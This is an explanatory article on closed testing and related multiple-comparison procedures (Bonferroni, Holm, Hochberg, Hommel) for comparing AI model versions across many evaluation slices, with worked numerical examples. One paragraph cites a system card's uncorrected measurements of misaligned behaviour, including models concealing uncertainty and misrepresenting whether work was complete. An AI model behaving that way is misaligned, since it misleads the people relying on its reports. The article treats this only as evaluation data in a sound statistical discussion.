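# Closed testing for comparisons of model versions across many evaluation slices

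## Why does comparing two model versions slice by slice produce false differences?

Closed testing is a statistical procedure for testing many hypotheses together while limiting the chance of making even one false claim. Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel set it out in 1976, and it became a standard tool in clinical trials, where one study often compares several doses or outcomes. AI evaluations also involve many comparisons. A developer usually runs the old and new versions of a model on the same test items, then scores each slice separately. A slice is a named subset of the items, such as those for one school subject, language, type of task or category of harm. With dozens of slices, some will show a difference between the versions by luck alone.

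For example, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the o1 model, reported that o1 beat the older GPT-4o on 54 of the 57 subcategories of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers school, university and professional subjects. It showed results for seven of the 57 and gave overall scores of 88.0% for GPT-4o and 90.8% for o1, but it gave no statistical test or error bars for the count.

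The count leaves little doubt that the two models differ somewhere. If they were equally good and each subject were an independent coin flip, the chance of 54 or more wins would be about two in ten trillion. Subjects are not independent, so the true chance is higher. But the count doesn't show which of the 54 subjects o1 really improved on, or whether it was really no better on the other three.

Developers still report comparisons slice by slice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, reports that Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six categories of a safety evaluation for users under 18. On a separate set of image tests, it reports a general improvement and adds that the one regression, on hateful content, is not statistically significant. It mentions no significance test for the improvements.

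Two months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 on simulated ChatGPT traffic, category by category, and tested each change for significance "without correcting for multiple comparisons".

Most published benchmark studies run no statistical tests, so they have none to correct for multiple comparisons. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 reviewers read 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks, and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites this figure as the share that report any statistics, which is a broader category than the reviewers recorded. The articles come from six machine-learning and language-processing conferences up to 2024, so they provide little evidence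 about what the large labs do in their own releases. At most 16% of the articles also corrected for the number of comparisons, and the share is probably far lower.

### Testing one slice

Suppose that both versions answer the same 100 items of one slice, with these invented results:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 70 | 4 |
| **Old version wrong** | 14 | 12 |

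The old version scores 74% and the new one 84%. The paired difference, which is the new version's score minus the old version's on each item, averaged over the slice, is 10 points. All of it comes from the 18 of the slice's 100 items that are discordant, meaning that exactly one version gets them right.

The new version did better on these 100 items, but we need statistics to judge whether it would do better on other items of the same kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the items as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions. The null hypothesis for the slice is that the two versions do not differ on that population. A p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed. The analyst picks a threshold α in advance, usually 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is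 at or below it. A valid test at level α therefore rejects a true null hypothesis with probability at most α.

For right-or-wrong scores, McNemar's exact test calculates the p-value from the discordant items alone. If the versions do not differ, each discordant item is equally likely to favour either one, so the number favouring the old version is distributed like the number of heads in 18 fair coin tosses. The chance of four or fewer heads is 4,048/262,144, or 0.0154. Doubling it to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives p = 0.031. At α = 0.05, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis and reports an improvement.

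Miller's route goes through the standard error, which also works for scores with partial credit. Write dᵢ for the new version's score on item i minus the old version's, and d̄ for the average of these over the n items. The standard error of the paired difference, roughly how far d̄ would stray from its true value on a fresh draw of items, is

SE = √[ Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n − 1) / n ]

In the example, fourteen of the dᵢ are +1, four are −1 and the rest are 0, so the standard error is 4.1 points. A 95% confidence interval, d̄ ± 1.96 × SE, runs from about 2 to 18 points. An analyst who ignored the pairing and combined the two versions' separate standard errors would get a standard error of 5.7 points and an interval that includes zero. Pairing helps because the same items tend to be easy or hard for both versions, and subtracting the scores cancels this shared variation. In one of Miller's worked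 cases, the two models' scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, and pairing halves the variance of the difference without requiring more data. (The paper gives the reduction as a third, which is an arithmetic slip, since its own formula takes the variance from 1/6 to 1/12.) The formula assumes that items are independent draws, so questions that share a passage of text need a different standard error, often a larger one.

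Dividing 10 points by 4.1 gives a z-score of 2.4 and a p-value of about 0.016, half the exact test's p-value. The z-score relies on a normal approximation, and 18 informative items are few for that. Arawjo objects to such approximations for small test sets for the same reason, and evalstats, the software that accompanies the paper, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. A slice is always smaller than its benchmark, so the exact test is the safer choice for right-or-wrong scores.

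The model itself also adds noise, because language models usually sample their answers and may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Miller considers a benchmark on which the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. A model compared with itself there would produce discordant results on a third of the items, on average. With slices of 100 items, the standard error of that self-comparison is 5.8 points, and the widest gap among 57 independent slices would be 15 points or more about half the time. The noise is smaller on benchmarks where models score near 90%, and averaging several answers per item reduces it.

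Very small slices are more prone to false differences. In the o1 announcement, OpenAI also split GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, into biology, chemistry and physics. With a majority vote over 64 sampled answers, the biology score fell from 73.7% for the early version, o1-preview, to 68.4% for o1. With single answers, it rose from 65.9% to 69.2%. The majority-vote scores match 14 and 13 right answers out of 19, so the five-point drop probably comes from one question.

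Even before any correction, tests like these can contradict a count of wins. Miller invents two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, and compares them on three benchmarks. Dreadnought wins two, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, and Galleon wins one by 2.5. Only Galleon's win, on a benchmark with 5,000 questions, is statistically significant at the 5% level. Dreadnought's 3.1-point win came on a benchmark with 164 questions.

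### Testing fifty-seven slices

A 5% risk of error is tolerable for one test, but the chance of at least one error grows with the number of tests. Suppose two versions do not differ on any of 57 slices, as in MMLU. Testing each slice at 0.05 produces 57 × 0.05 = 2.85 false positives on average. If the slices are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵⁷, or 94.6%. With ten slices the chance is 40%, and with twenty it is 64%.

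The average of 2.85 false positives holds even if the slices depend on one another, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. The 94.6% chance of at least one false positive requires independent slices. Both figures also assume that each test has a false positive rate of exactly 5%. McNemar's exact test usually has a lower rate, because it is based on whole-number counts and its p-values therefore move in steps. With 18 discordant items, the least uneven split that reaches significance is 14 to 4, which makes the actual rate 3.1%. Across 57 independent slices like that, the chance of at least one false positive would still be 83%.

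If the two versions don't differ on any slice, about half of the false positives will look like improvements and half like regressions, so a release note listing one or two of each is what we would expect from chance alone. False positives also occur when some of the differences are real. If 12 of 57 slices come out significant, two or three of the 12 may well be false, and a reader who knows only that all 12 had p-values below 0.05 cannot tell which.

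OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 used a looser significance threshold of 0.1. At that threshold, ten unchanged categories produce one false flag on average, and if the categories are independent, the chance of at least one is 65%. OpenAI flagged two changes in disallowed content: a 40% rise in sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and a fall of roughly 40% in disallowed mental-health responses. A parallel test for misaligned behaviour, also uncorrected for multiple comparisons, flagged a 10% drop in concealed uncertainty and a drop of about 30% in misrepresenting whether work was complete. OpenAI's stated purpose was to identify changes that are unlikely to be due to noise, and for that the number of categories matters. A loose threshold makes sense for a screen meant to miss as few regressions as possible.

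### Limiting the chance of any false claim

A family is a set of hypotheses whose errors statisticians count together. The familywise error rate (FWER) is the probability of rejecting at least one true null hypothesis in the family. In the example with no real differences, testing 57 independent slices at the 0.05 level gives an FWER of 94.6%.

A procedure controls this rate weakly if it keeps the rate at or below α when every null hypothesis in the family is true, and strongly if it does so under any combination of true and false null hypotheses.

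Suppose an analyst first runs one overall test at 0.05 of whether the versions differ anywhere, and tests the individual slices at 0.05 only if the overall test rejects. If the versions do not differ at all, the overall test rejects at most 5% of the time, so the procedure has weak control. But if the new version is much better at one subject, say law, and identical on the other 56, the overall test will nearly always reject because of law. The analyst will then test 56 true null hypotheses with no correction for multiple testing, and the chance of at least one false claim among them is 94.3% if the tests are independent. New versions nearly always differ from old ones somewhere, so weak control protects against a situation that hardly ever arises. Like a rejection by the overall test, o1's 54 wins out of 57 are excellent evidence of a difference somewhere, but they do not justify testing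 each subject at 0.05 afterwards.

The Bonferroni correction is the simplest procedure with strong control. With m slices, the analyst tests each one at α/m instead of α. Suppose m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true. The analyst wrongly rejects each of these with probability at most α/m. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, so the familywise error rate is at most m₀ × α/m, which cannot exceed α. This bound holds regardless of which null hypotheses are true or how the slices depend on one another.

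For 57 slices, the threshold drops from 0.05 to 0.00088. The invented slice's p-value of 0.031 is far above that. To meet the threshold with 18 discordant items, the slice would need a split of at least 17 to 1 instead of 14 to 4.

Bonferroni can miss real drops even with far fewer slices. OpenAI also ran GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 on difficult prompts in eight categories of disallowed content. Sol scored higher in four, lower in three and the same in one. OpenAI described the new models as similar to earlier ones except on gore, where Sol's score fell from 0.800 to 0.708. The gore scores of all seven models in the comparison fit whole numbers out of 65, so the fall was probably from 52 acceptable responses to 46. A gap of six requires at least six discordant prompts. If there were exactly six, all against Sol, McNemar's test would give p = 0.031, and any more discordant prompts would raise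 it. Bonferroni for eight categories requires 0.00625, so this drop could not have passed, whatever the individual responses were. The drop may well be real, though, since the smaller models released with Sol, Terra and Luna, scored even lower on gore, at 0.600 and 0.585.

When the slices are independent and none of them differ, Bonferroni is only slightly conservative, with a familywise error rate of 4.9% for 57 slices against a permitted 5%. It is more conservative when some slices really differ. If 30 of the 57 do, only 27 true null hypotheses could be wrongly rejected, yet Bonferroni still divides α by 57. An analyst does not know in advance how many null hypotheses are true, but the data provide some information about this, and closed testing can use it while keeping strong control of the familywise error rate.

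## How does closed testing limit the chance of any false claim?

Bonferroni divides α by the number of slices to allow for the possibility that the versions don't differ on any of them. *On Closed Testing Procedures with Special Reference to Ordered Analysis of Variance* (Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel, 1976) sets out closed testing, which examines every possible set of unchanged slices separately. Strong evidence on some slices can therefore make the correction less strict for the others.

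A slice hypothesis is the null hypothesis for one slice, and an intersection hypothesis is the hypothesis that every slice hypothesis in a given group is true. A group may consist of a single slice. The procedure has three steps:

1. Form the intersection hypothesis for every group of slices. With m slices, there are 2ᵐ − 1 groups.
2. Test each intersection hypothesis at level α, with no correction for the number of tests. These are the local tests.
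3. Reject a slice hypothesis only if the local tests reject every intersection hypothesis that includes it.

A local test is valid if it rejects with probability at most α whenever the versions do not differ on any slice in the group, whether or not they differ on other slices. The simplest choice is the Bonferroni test, which multiplies the smallest p-value in a group of k slices by k and rejects if the result is at most α.

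### Three slices and seven groups

Suppose that a comparison covers three slices, with these invented results:

| Slice | Items only the new version gets right | Items only the old version gets right | p-value (McNemar's exact test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 13 | 2 | 0.0074 |
| Biology | 15 | 4 | 0.0192 |
| History | 14 | 4 | 0.0309 |

History has the same 14-to-4 split as the example in the previous section. With three slices, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of 0.0167 or less, so only law passes.

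Closed testing requires seven local tests:

| Group | Smallest p-value | Multiplied by | Local p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, biology, history | 0.0074 | 3 | 0.0222 |
| Law, biology | 0.0074 | 2 | 0.0148 |
| Law, history | 0.0074 | 2 | 0.0148 |
| Biology, history | 0.0192 | 2 | 0.0384 |
| Law | 0.0074 | 1 | 0.0074 |
| Biology | 0.0192 | 1 | 0.0192 |
| History | 0.0309 | 1 | 0.0309 |

All seven local p-values are below 0.05, so the analyst can reject all three slice hypotheses, with the same familywise error rate as Bonferroni.

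The adjusted p-value of a slice is the smallest familywise level at which the procedure would reject its hypothesis. Because the procedure must also reject the hypothesis for every group that includes the slice, the adjusted p-value equals the largest local p-value among those groups. For law, the local p-values are 0.0222, 0.0148, 0.0148 and 0.0074, so the adjusted p-value is 0.0222. Biology and history both have an adjusted p-value of 0.0384, which is the local p-value of the group containing only those two slices.

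One slice's result can therefore affect whether another slice's claim holds. Suppose one of the 15 biology items had gone the other way, making the split 14 to 5. Biology's p-value would rise to 0.064, leaving history's 0.0309 as the smallest in the biology and history group. Doubling it gives 0.0618, so the local test would not reject, and history would lose its claim although none of its answers had changed. The test would no longer rule out that both slices are unchanged, and two unchanged slices give two chances for a result like history's to arise by luck.

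### Why the error rate stays below α

Let T be the set of all slices on which the versions do not differ. If T is empty, no false claim is possible. Otherwise, the intersection hypothesis for T is true, and its local test rejects it with probability at most α. A false claim means rejecting some slice hypothesis in T. Step 3 allows this only if the local tests have rejected every group that includes the slice, and T is one of those groups. So

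FWER = P(reject at least one slice hypothesis in T) ≤ P(the local test rejects T) ≤ α.

Romano, Shaikh and Wolf (2011), in *Consonance and the Closure Method in Multiple Testing*, give essentially this proof.

For example, suppose that the versions differ on law but not on biology or history. T is then the biology and history group, and any false claim requires an error in that group's test. The analyst does not know which of the seven tests is the test of T, and so has to run them all. The test of biology alone also has up to a 5% chance of a false rejection, but that error leads to a false claim only if the test of biology and history together also rejects. The analyst can therefore run all seven tests at 0.05 without further correction.

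The two-stage scheme in the previous section runs one overall test and then an uncorrected test of each slice, so it skips the groups in between. In this example, it would never test biology and history together, which is the test that matters. With only two slices, there are no groups in between, so the two-stage scheme is a closed test.

The proof uses the probability of a single event and does not add or multiply probabilities across slices. It therefore needs no assumption about how the slices' results depend on one another, beyond what makes each local test valid. Bonferroni local tests are valid under any dependence, while others, such as those of Simes and Fisher, need conditions on it. Closed testing cannot correct a slice's faulty p-value, such as one that ignores passages of text shared between questions, and the error carries over to the groups that include that slice.

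The analyst also has to choose α before seeing the results, though a table of adjusted p-values makes it tempting to choose afterwards. In *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values*, Hartog and Lei (2026) score each study 1/α if it makes a false claim at its chosen level α, and 0 otherwise, and require an average score of at most 1. With a fixed α, this is the ordinary familywise guarantee. If the analyst always sets α to the smallest adjusted p-value, the average can be infinite, even with independent slices and Bonferroni local tests. They instead use e-values, non-negative statistics that average at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Closed testing with e-values meets their requirement even when the analyst chooses α after seeing the results, but for a test set of fixed size, e-values may detect far fewer real differences than p-values.

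### Before and after 1976

*The Partitioning Principle* (Finner and Strassburger, 2002) credits Marcus and colleagues with first stating the closure principle explicitly, but cites similar ideas from earlier decades, including work by Fisher in 1935, Newman in 1939, Keuls in 1952 and Tukey in 1953. Gabriel published a general theory of simultaneous tests in 1969, which included coherence and consonance, two concepts that later work on closed testing relies on. Peritz wrote a note on multiple comparisons in 1970.

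The "ordered analysis of variance" in the 1976 title compares group means when the groups have a natural order, such as increasing doses of a drug. Marcus and colleagues also proposed a closed test for comparing several treatments with one control, improving on the standard method that Dunnett published in 1955. *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) gives the thresholds for nine treatments and a control, with four observations each. Dunnett's method requires every treatment's t-statistic to reach 2.54. The closed test requires only the largest to reach 2.54, and the threshold then drops to 2.50 for the next largest and so on down to 1.70 for the smallest.

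### From 2ᵐ − 1 tests to m steps

Testing every group becomes impractical as the number of slices grows. Twenty slices form 1,048,575 groups. The 57 subjects of MMLU form about 144 quadrillion, which would take four and a half years to test at a billion local tests a second. With Bonferroni local tests, however, at most one comparison per slice is needed to get exactly the same result.

The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, p₍₁₎ ≤ p₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ p₍ₘ₎. The slice with p₍₁₎ has the smallest p-value in every group that includes it, so the local test of such a group compares p₍₁₎ with α/k, where k is the size of the group. This threshold is strictest for the group of all m slices. If p₍₁₎ ≤ α/m, the local tests reject every group that includes this slice, and the analyst rejects the slice's own hypothesis. With 57 slices, this one comparison replaces just over half of the 144 quadrillion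 tests.

The groups without that slice remain. Among them, p₍₂₎ is the smallest p-value in every group where it occurs, and the hardest group to reject is the one with all m − 1 remaining slices. The analyst therefore checks whether p₍₂₎ ≤ α/(m − 1), then whether p₍₃₎ ≤ α/(m − 2), and so on until a comparison fails. The failure means that the local test does not reject the group of all remaining slices. Every remaining slice belongs to that group, so the analyst cannot reject any of their hypotheses and stops.

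This is Holm's procedure. The adjusted p-value of the slice in position j is the largest of m × p₍₁₎, (m − 1) × p₍₂₎, …, (m − j + 1) × p₍ⱼ₎, capped at 1. For law, biology and history, the products are 0.0222, 0.0384 and 0.0309, which give the same adjusted p-values as the full table of groups.

Holm proved the result directly. If m₀ of the null hypotheses are true, then with probability at least 1 − α all of their p-values exceed α/m₀, so the procedure stops before rejecting any of them. Holm knew the 1976 paper and thought that Marcus and colleagues had missed this simple, general procedure. In *A stagewise rejective multiple test procedure based on a modified Bonferroni test* (1988), Hommel later used closed testing to build a different procedure, with local tests that Simes proposed in 1986.

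Holm's procedure rejects everything that Bonferroni rejects, and sometimes more, under the same assumptions, so there is no reason to prefer plain Bonferroni for deciding which slices differ. The gain depends on how many slices show large differences. In Holm's example of ten independent tests, four have no real effect, four have effects of six standard errors, and two have effects of three. Bonferroni detects both of the three-standard-error effects with probability 0.439, and Holm's procedure does so with probability 0.565.

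With 57 slices, Bonferroni's threshold is 0.00088 for every slice. Holm's threshold rises with each rejection, to 0.00096 after five and 0.00185 (0.05/27) after 30. After 30 rejections, a slice with 18 discordant items can pass with a split of 16 to 2 (p = 0.0013), whereas Bonferroni requires 17 to 1. History's split of 14 to 4 would pass only if the other 56 hypotheses had already been rejected.

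Holm's procedure also does not account for any known dependence between the tests. For the nine treatments and a control, the largest t-statistic must reach 2.71 under Holm's procedure but only 2.54 under the closed test of Marcus and colleagues, which accounts for the control shared by all nine comparisons.

The same reduction to m ordered groups works for other local tests that use only the smallest p-value in each group, as Westfall, Zaykin and Young explain in *Multiple Tests for Genetic Effects in Association Studies*. They also describe shortcuts for Simes and Fisher local tests that take on the order of m² operations, or about 3,000 for 57 slices.

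### Rejecting a group without rejecting any slice

A closed test is always coherent, meaning that if it rejects a slice hypothesis, it also rejects every intersection hypothesis that includes it. A closed test is consonant if, whenever it rejects an intersection hypothesis, it also rejects at least one slice hypothesis in that intersection. Holm's procedure is consonant, but many closed tests are not.

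Romano and colleagues give an example with two independent z-scores, both equal to 1.83. One way to test the pair is to add their squares and reject if the sum exceeds 5.99. Here the sum is 6.70, so the local test rejects. But neither z-score exceeds 1.96, the cutoff for a single slice. The analyst can say that the versions differ on at least one of the two slices, but can't say which one.

If the local test for the pair instead uses the larger z-score, it rejects when that score exceeds about 2.24. Any score that large also exceeds 1.96, so rejecting the pair always means rejecting at least one slice hypothesis too.

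A test that lacks consonance uses part of the pair's 5% error allowance on outcomes like 1.83 and 1.83, which don't lead to a claim about either slice. Romano and colleagues show that an analyst can remove such outcomes from the rejection region and, in many cases, add others that do lead to a claim. This raises the chance of detecting a real difference while keeping the same limit on the familywise error rate. They accept that rejecting the group alone can still be useful, for instance as a sign of a diffuse effect that deserves a larger study. A developer who only wants to know whether anything has changed might therefore prefer the sum of squares.

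### Why other procedures cannot do better

Sonnemann showed in 1982 that every coherent procedure with familywise error control is a closed test. In 1988 Sonnemann and Finner added that an analyst can replace any incoherent procedure with a coherent one that rejects at least as many hypotheses. An analyst looking for a better procedure therefore needs to consider only closed tests.

Any procedure with a familywise error rate of at most α gives a closed test that makes every claim the original procedure makes. The local test for a group of slices rejects whenever the original procedure rejects the hypothesis for at least one slice in the group. If the versions do not differ on any slice in the group, every such rejection is a false claim, so the local test rejects with probability at most α and is valid. If the original procedure rejects the hypothesis for law, for example, the local tests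 reject every group that includes law, so closed testing rejects the hypothesis for law too.

Rebuilding a procedure this way can also show that it is stricter than necessary. For Bonferroni with 57 slices, the local test of a pair rejects if either p-value is at or below 0.05/57. Its error rate is at most 0.0018, although closed testing permits 0.05. If the analyst instead uses the full 0.05 in every group, by setting the threshold to 0.05/k for a group of k slices, Bonferroni becomes Holm's procedure.

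Goeman, Hemerik and Solari (2019) use the same example in *Only Closed Testing Procedures are Admissible for Controlling False Discovery Proportions* and prove a much broader result about procedures that limit the number or proportion of false claims in any set of hypotheses. Familywise control is a special case. They assume that adding hypotheses to a family never strengthens the conclusions about those already in it. Every such procedure is then either equivalent to a closed test or uniformly improved by one, meaning that the closed test always concludes at least as much and sometimes more. A procedure is admissible if no other procedure uniformly improves it. They show that, for these broader claims, a closed test is admissible exactly when all its local tests are. If the aim is only to reject single hypotheses with familywise control, an admissible procedure must also be one that consonant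 local tests can produce.

Many closed tests are admissible, and one may be good at detecting a single large change while another is good at detecting many small ones. The theorem doesn't determine which local tests to use. Goeman and colleagues say, however, that Holm's procedure can't be uniformly improved for a fixed family if the dependence between the tests is arbitrary. To reject more hypotheses with the same p-values, an analyst has to know something about that dependence or about the distributions of the p-values. For instance, McNemar's p-values can take only certain values, and Westfall and colleagues show how resampling can make use of this.

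### Partitioning the possibilities

Finner and Strassburger found a way to improve some closed tests by dividing the possibilities into cases that do not overlap. In closed testing, several hypotheses can be true at once. If the versions do not differ on law, biology or history, all seven intersection hypotheses are true. Under the partitioning principle, each case specifies exactly which slices are unchanged and which differ, so only one of the eight cases for three slices can be true. The analyst tests the seven cases with at least one unchanged slice, each at level α, and rejects a slice hypothesis after rejecting every case in which that slice is unchanged. At most one of the seven rejections can be a false rejection, so the familywise error rate is again at most α.

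In closed testing, the test of biology and history must keep its error rate below α whether or not the versions differ on law. Partitioning requires this only when they do differ on law, and the weaker requirement can permit a lower threshold. For hypotheses of exactly zero difference, however, Finner and Strassburger say that a meaningful improvement is often impossible. A test that uses only the biology and history results typically has the same error rate whether or not the versions differ on law.

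The gains come with hypotheses that cover a range of values, including those about direction. Developers usually want to report that a slice improved, not just that it differs. Holm supports such claims by testing two one-sided hypotheses for each slice, that the new version is no better and that it is no worse. Three slices then give six hypotheses, and the thresholds for the one-sided p-values are 0.05/6, 0.05/5 and 0.05/4. They loosen slowly because the hypothesis that law got no worse stays in the family after the analyst has concluded that law improved. Law (one-sided p = 0.0037) and biology (0.0096) pass, but history's 0.0154 exceeds 0.0125, so the analyst cannot conclude that history improved under this stricter guarantee.

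Finner and Strassburger study a version of this problem with a tolerance δ, where each slice is worse by more than δ, better by more than δ, or somewhere between. For three slices, closed testing has 63 intersection hypotheses and partitioning has 27 cases. They also describe a stronger form of partitioning, which sets each threshold based on the other rejections that a claim requires. For independent, normally distributed estimates, this form no longer corrects for the remaining hypotheses about slices that the analyst has already decided. This result builds on work by Shaffer from 1980.

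Brannath and Kluge (2026) show in *Principles in Harmony* that closed testing and partitioning involve the same computation. They write each possible combination of true and false null hypotheses across m slices as a string of zeros and ones, with 0 for true and 1 for false. Under both principles, the analyst tests the strings and rejects a slice's null hypothesis if the tests reject every string with a 0 in that slice's position. The principles differ only in the circumstances in which each test must keep its error rate below α. Shortcuts for closed testing therefore also work for partitioning.

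Brannath and Kluge also relax the condition for a shortcut. Suppose that the tests have rejected a group and every larger group that contains it. Consonance requires that the group include a slice for which every group containing that slice is rejected, even groups with slices from outside the original group. Their "weak consonance" requires this only for groups within the original one. This is enough for a stepwise procedure like Holm's, with at most m local tests, because any group that extends further includes a slice from an earlier step and has already been rejected.

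Brannath and Kluge mainly aim to compute simultaneous confidence intervals, which for model comparisons would give a lower bound on every slice's improvement. Holm had noted that his procedure yields no narrower intervals than Bonferroni. Brannath and Kluge replace the zeros and ones with a scale of possible effect sizes. Their algorithm starts at the bottom of the scale and raises the bound for one hypothesis at a time, as long as the tests reject. On a scale with a fixed number of steps, the number of tests grows in proportion to the number of hypotheses, whereas in a full search it would grow exponentially. For continuous effects, they generalise Holm's procedure so that a hypothesis loses its share of α gradually as its lower bound rises, instead of all at once when the analyst rejects it.

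## Which test should each group of slices get?

A closed test can use any valid local test for each group, and the choice strongly affects which differences it can find. It is also the analyst's only choice when comparing two versions on slices that share no items. In that case, any combination of slice hypotheses can be true while the rest are false. For example, two versions that perform equally well on law may or may not differ on biology. Statisticians call this the free combinations condition, and it means that all 2ᵐ − 1 groups of the m slices are distinct hypotheses, none of which logic alone can rule out. The condition would fail if the family also had a "science" slice that pooled the biology, chemistry and physics items, because versions that do not differ on any of the three subjects cannot differ on science.

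### Four local tests

Take a group of k slices, with p-values p₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ p₍ₖ₎ from smallest to largest.

| Local test | Rejects the group if |
|---|---|
| Bonferroni | k × p₍₁₎ ≤ α |
| Simes | k × p₍ⱼ₎ / j ≤ α for at least one j from 1 to k |
| Fisher | −2 × (ln p₁ + … + ln pₖ) ≥ c₂ₖ |
| Sum of squares | z₁² + … + zₖ² ≥ cₖ |

Here zᵢ is the z-score for slice i's two-sided p-value, and c_d is the value that a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom exceeds with probability α.

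The Bonferroni test uses only the smallest p-value. If the slices are independent, Šidák's version can replace the threshold α/k with 1 − (1 − α)^(1/k), but for 57 slices this only raises it from 0.00088 to 0.00090. Simes' test compares the smallest p-value with α/k, the second smallest with 2α/k, and so on up to the largest, which it compares with α. It therefore rejects whenever the Bonferroni test does, and also when several p-values are moderately small.

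Fisher's test combines evidence from every slice by summing −2 ln p, where p is the slice's p-value. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, explains where the test's critical value comes from. If the versions do not differ on a slice, its p-value is uniform between 0 and 1, so −2 ln p has a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The sum over k independent slices has 2k degrees of freedom. A p-value of 0.001 adds 13.8 to the sum, and one of 0.80 adds 0.4. The sum of squares works in much the same way.

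With independent slices and uniform p-values, the Simes, Fisher and sum-of-squares tests all have an error rate of exactly α. They differ in the patterns they detect, as two invented sets of ten slices show:

| Overall p-value | One slice at 0.001, nine at 0.80 | Ten slices at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.010 | 1 |
| Simes | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| Fisher | 0.60 | 0.0008 |
| Sum of squares | 0.33 | 0.0026 |

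In the first set, one slice changed a lot and the other nine look unchanged. Bonferroni and Simes reject the overall null hypothesis, but Fisher does not. Its sum is only 17.8, against a critical value of 31.4, because the nine slices add little to the sum but add 18 degrees of freedom, which raises the critical value. In the second set, no slice is significant even before correction, yet ten p-values of 0.10 are very unlikely to arise by chance. Fisher's sum is 46.1, and both sum tests reject easily. The analyst has to choose the test before seeing the results, because running all four and keeping whichever rejects would raise the false positive rate.

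Stouffer's test adds the signed z-scores and divides by √k, so it takes account of direction, unlike either sum in the table. If the new version did better on all ten slices in the second set, the result would be 5.2, far stronger evidence than either unsigned sum gives. If it did better on five and worse on five, the result would be zero. Stouffer's test therefore suits a developer who expects a small gain everywhere, but it can miss a release that improves some abilities and worsens others.

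### Five slices, two answers

The difference between Bonferroni and Simes matters most when several slices have similar, fairly small p-values. Suppose slices 1 to 5 have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.016, 0.021 and 0.30, and α is 0.05. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.01, so only slice 1 passes. Holm's procedure, which is closed testing with Bonferroni local tests, rejects slice 1 and then compares 0.015 with 0.05/4 = 0.0125. Because 0.015 is larger, the procedure stops.

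The five slices form 31 groups, and the Bonferroni tests reject all but two. One is slice 5 alone, with a p-value of 0.30. The other is the group of slices 2 to 5, whose smallest p-value gives 4 × 0.015 = 0.06. That one failed test blocks the claims for slices 2, 3 and 4, since all three belong to the group.

Simes' test looks at the same four p-values differently:

| Position in the group | p-value | Simes threshold | At or below it? |
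|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.0125 | No |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.0250 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.0375 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.0500 | No |

Simes' test needs only one "yes", so it rejects the group, with a p-value of 4 × 0.021/3 = 0.028. It also rejects every other group except the one containing only slice 5. Closed testing with Simes local tests, which is Hommel's procedure, therefore rejects the hypotheses for slices 1 to 4.

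Hochberg's procedure, also from 1988, gets the same four rejections with less work. It uses Holm's products but starts with the largest p-value, which the analyst multiplies by 1, then multiplies the second largest by 2, and so on, until a product is at or below α. The procedure then rejects that slice's hypothesis and those of all slices with smaller p-values. Here 1 × 0.30 is above α and 2 × 0.021 = 0.042 is below it, so the procedure rejects the hypotheses for slices 1 to 4.

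| Slice | p-value | Bonferroni, adjusted | Holm, adjusted | Hochberg, adjusted | Hommel, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.075 | 0.060 | 0.042 | 0.0315 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.080 | 0.060 | 0.042 | 0.032 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.105 | 0.060 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Hochberg's procedure is safe whenever Simes' test is valid, because it never rejects more than Hommel's does. Suppose it stops at position j, so that p₍ⱼ₎ ≤ α/(m − j + 1). Take any group that includes a ≥ 1 of the j slices with the smallest p-values. The group has at most m − j other slices. Its a-th smallest p-value is at most α/(m − j + 1), and the Simes threshold for that p-value is at least aα/(a + m − j), which is at least α/(m − j + 1). Simes' test therefore rejects every such group.

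### Hommel's algorithm

Simes' test by itself supports a claim about a group, but not about its individual members. Simes suggested that, for exploratory purposes, an analyst could reject the j hypotheses with the smallest p-values, where j is the largest value satisfying p₍ⱼ₎ ≤ jα/m. Hommel shows that this procedure can fail badly to control the familywise error rate. With 100 independent tests, 50 with overwhelming effects and 50 with none, the chance of at least one false claim is 72.5%.

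Closed testing removes the problem, and Hommel found a way to carry it out without visiting every group:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. For each size i from 1 to m, run Simes' test on the i largest p-values. This is the hardest group of that size to reject.
3. Let h be the largest size at which the test does not reject. If it rejects at every size, reject all the slice hypotheses.
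4. Otherwise, reject every slice hypothesis with a p-value at or below α/h.

In the five-slice example, the test does not reject at size 1, where the p-value is 0.30. It rejects at size 2 because 0.021 is below 0.025, and it rejects at size 3 because 0.016 is below 0.0167. It also rejects at sizes 4 and 5. So h is 1, and the threshold for each slice is the full 0.05.

The procedure is Bonferroni with h in place of m, where h is the size of the largest group that could still be entirely unchanged. It rejects the hypothesis for any slice with a p-value at or below α/h. This works because the local tests reject every group containing that slice. They reject all groups of more than h slices, and in a group of h or fewer, the slice's p-value alone is small enough for Simes' test to reject.

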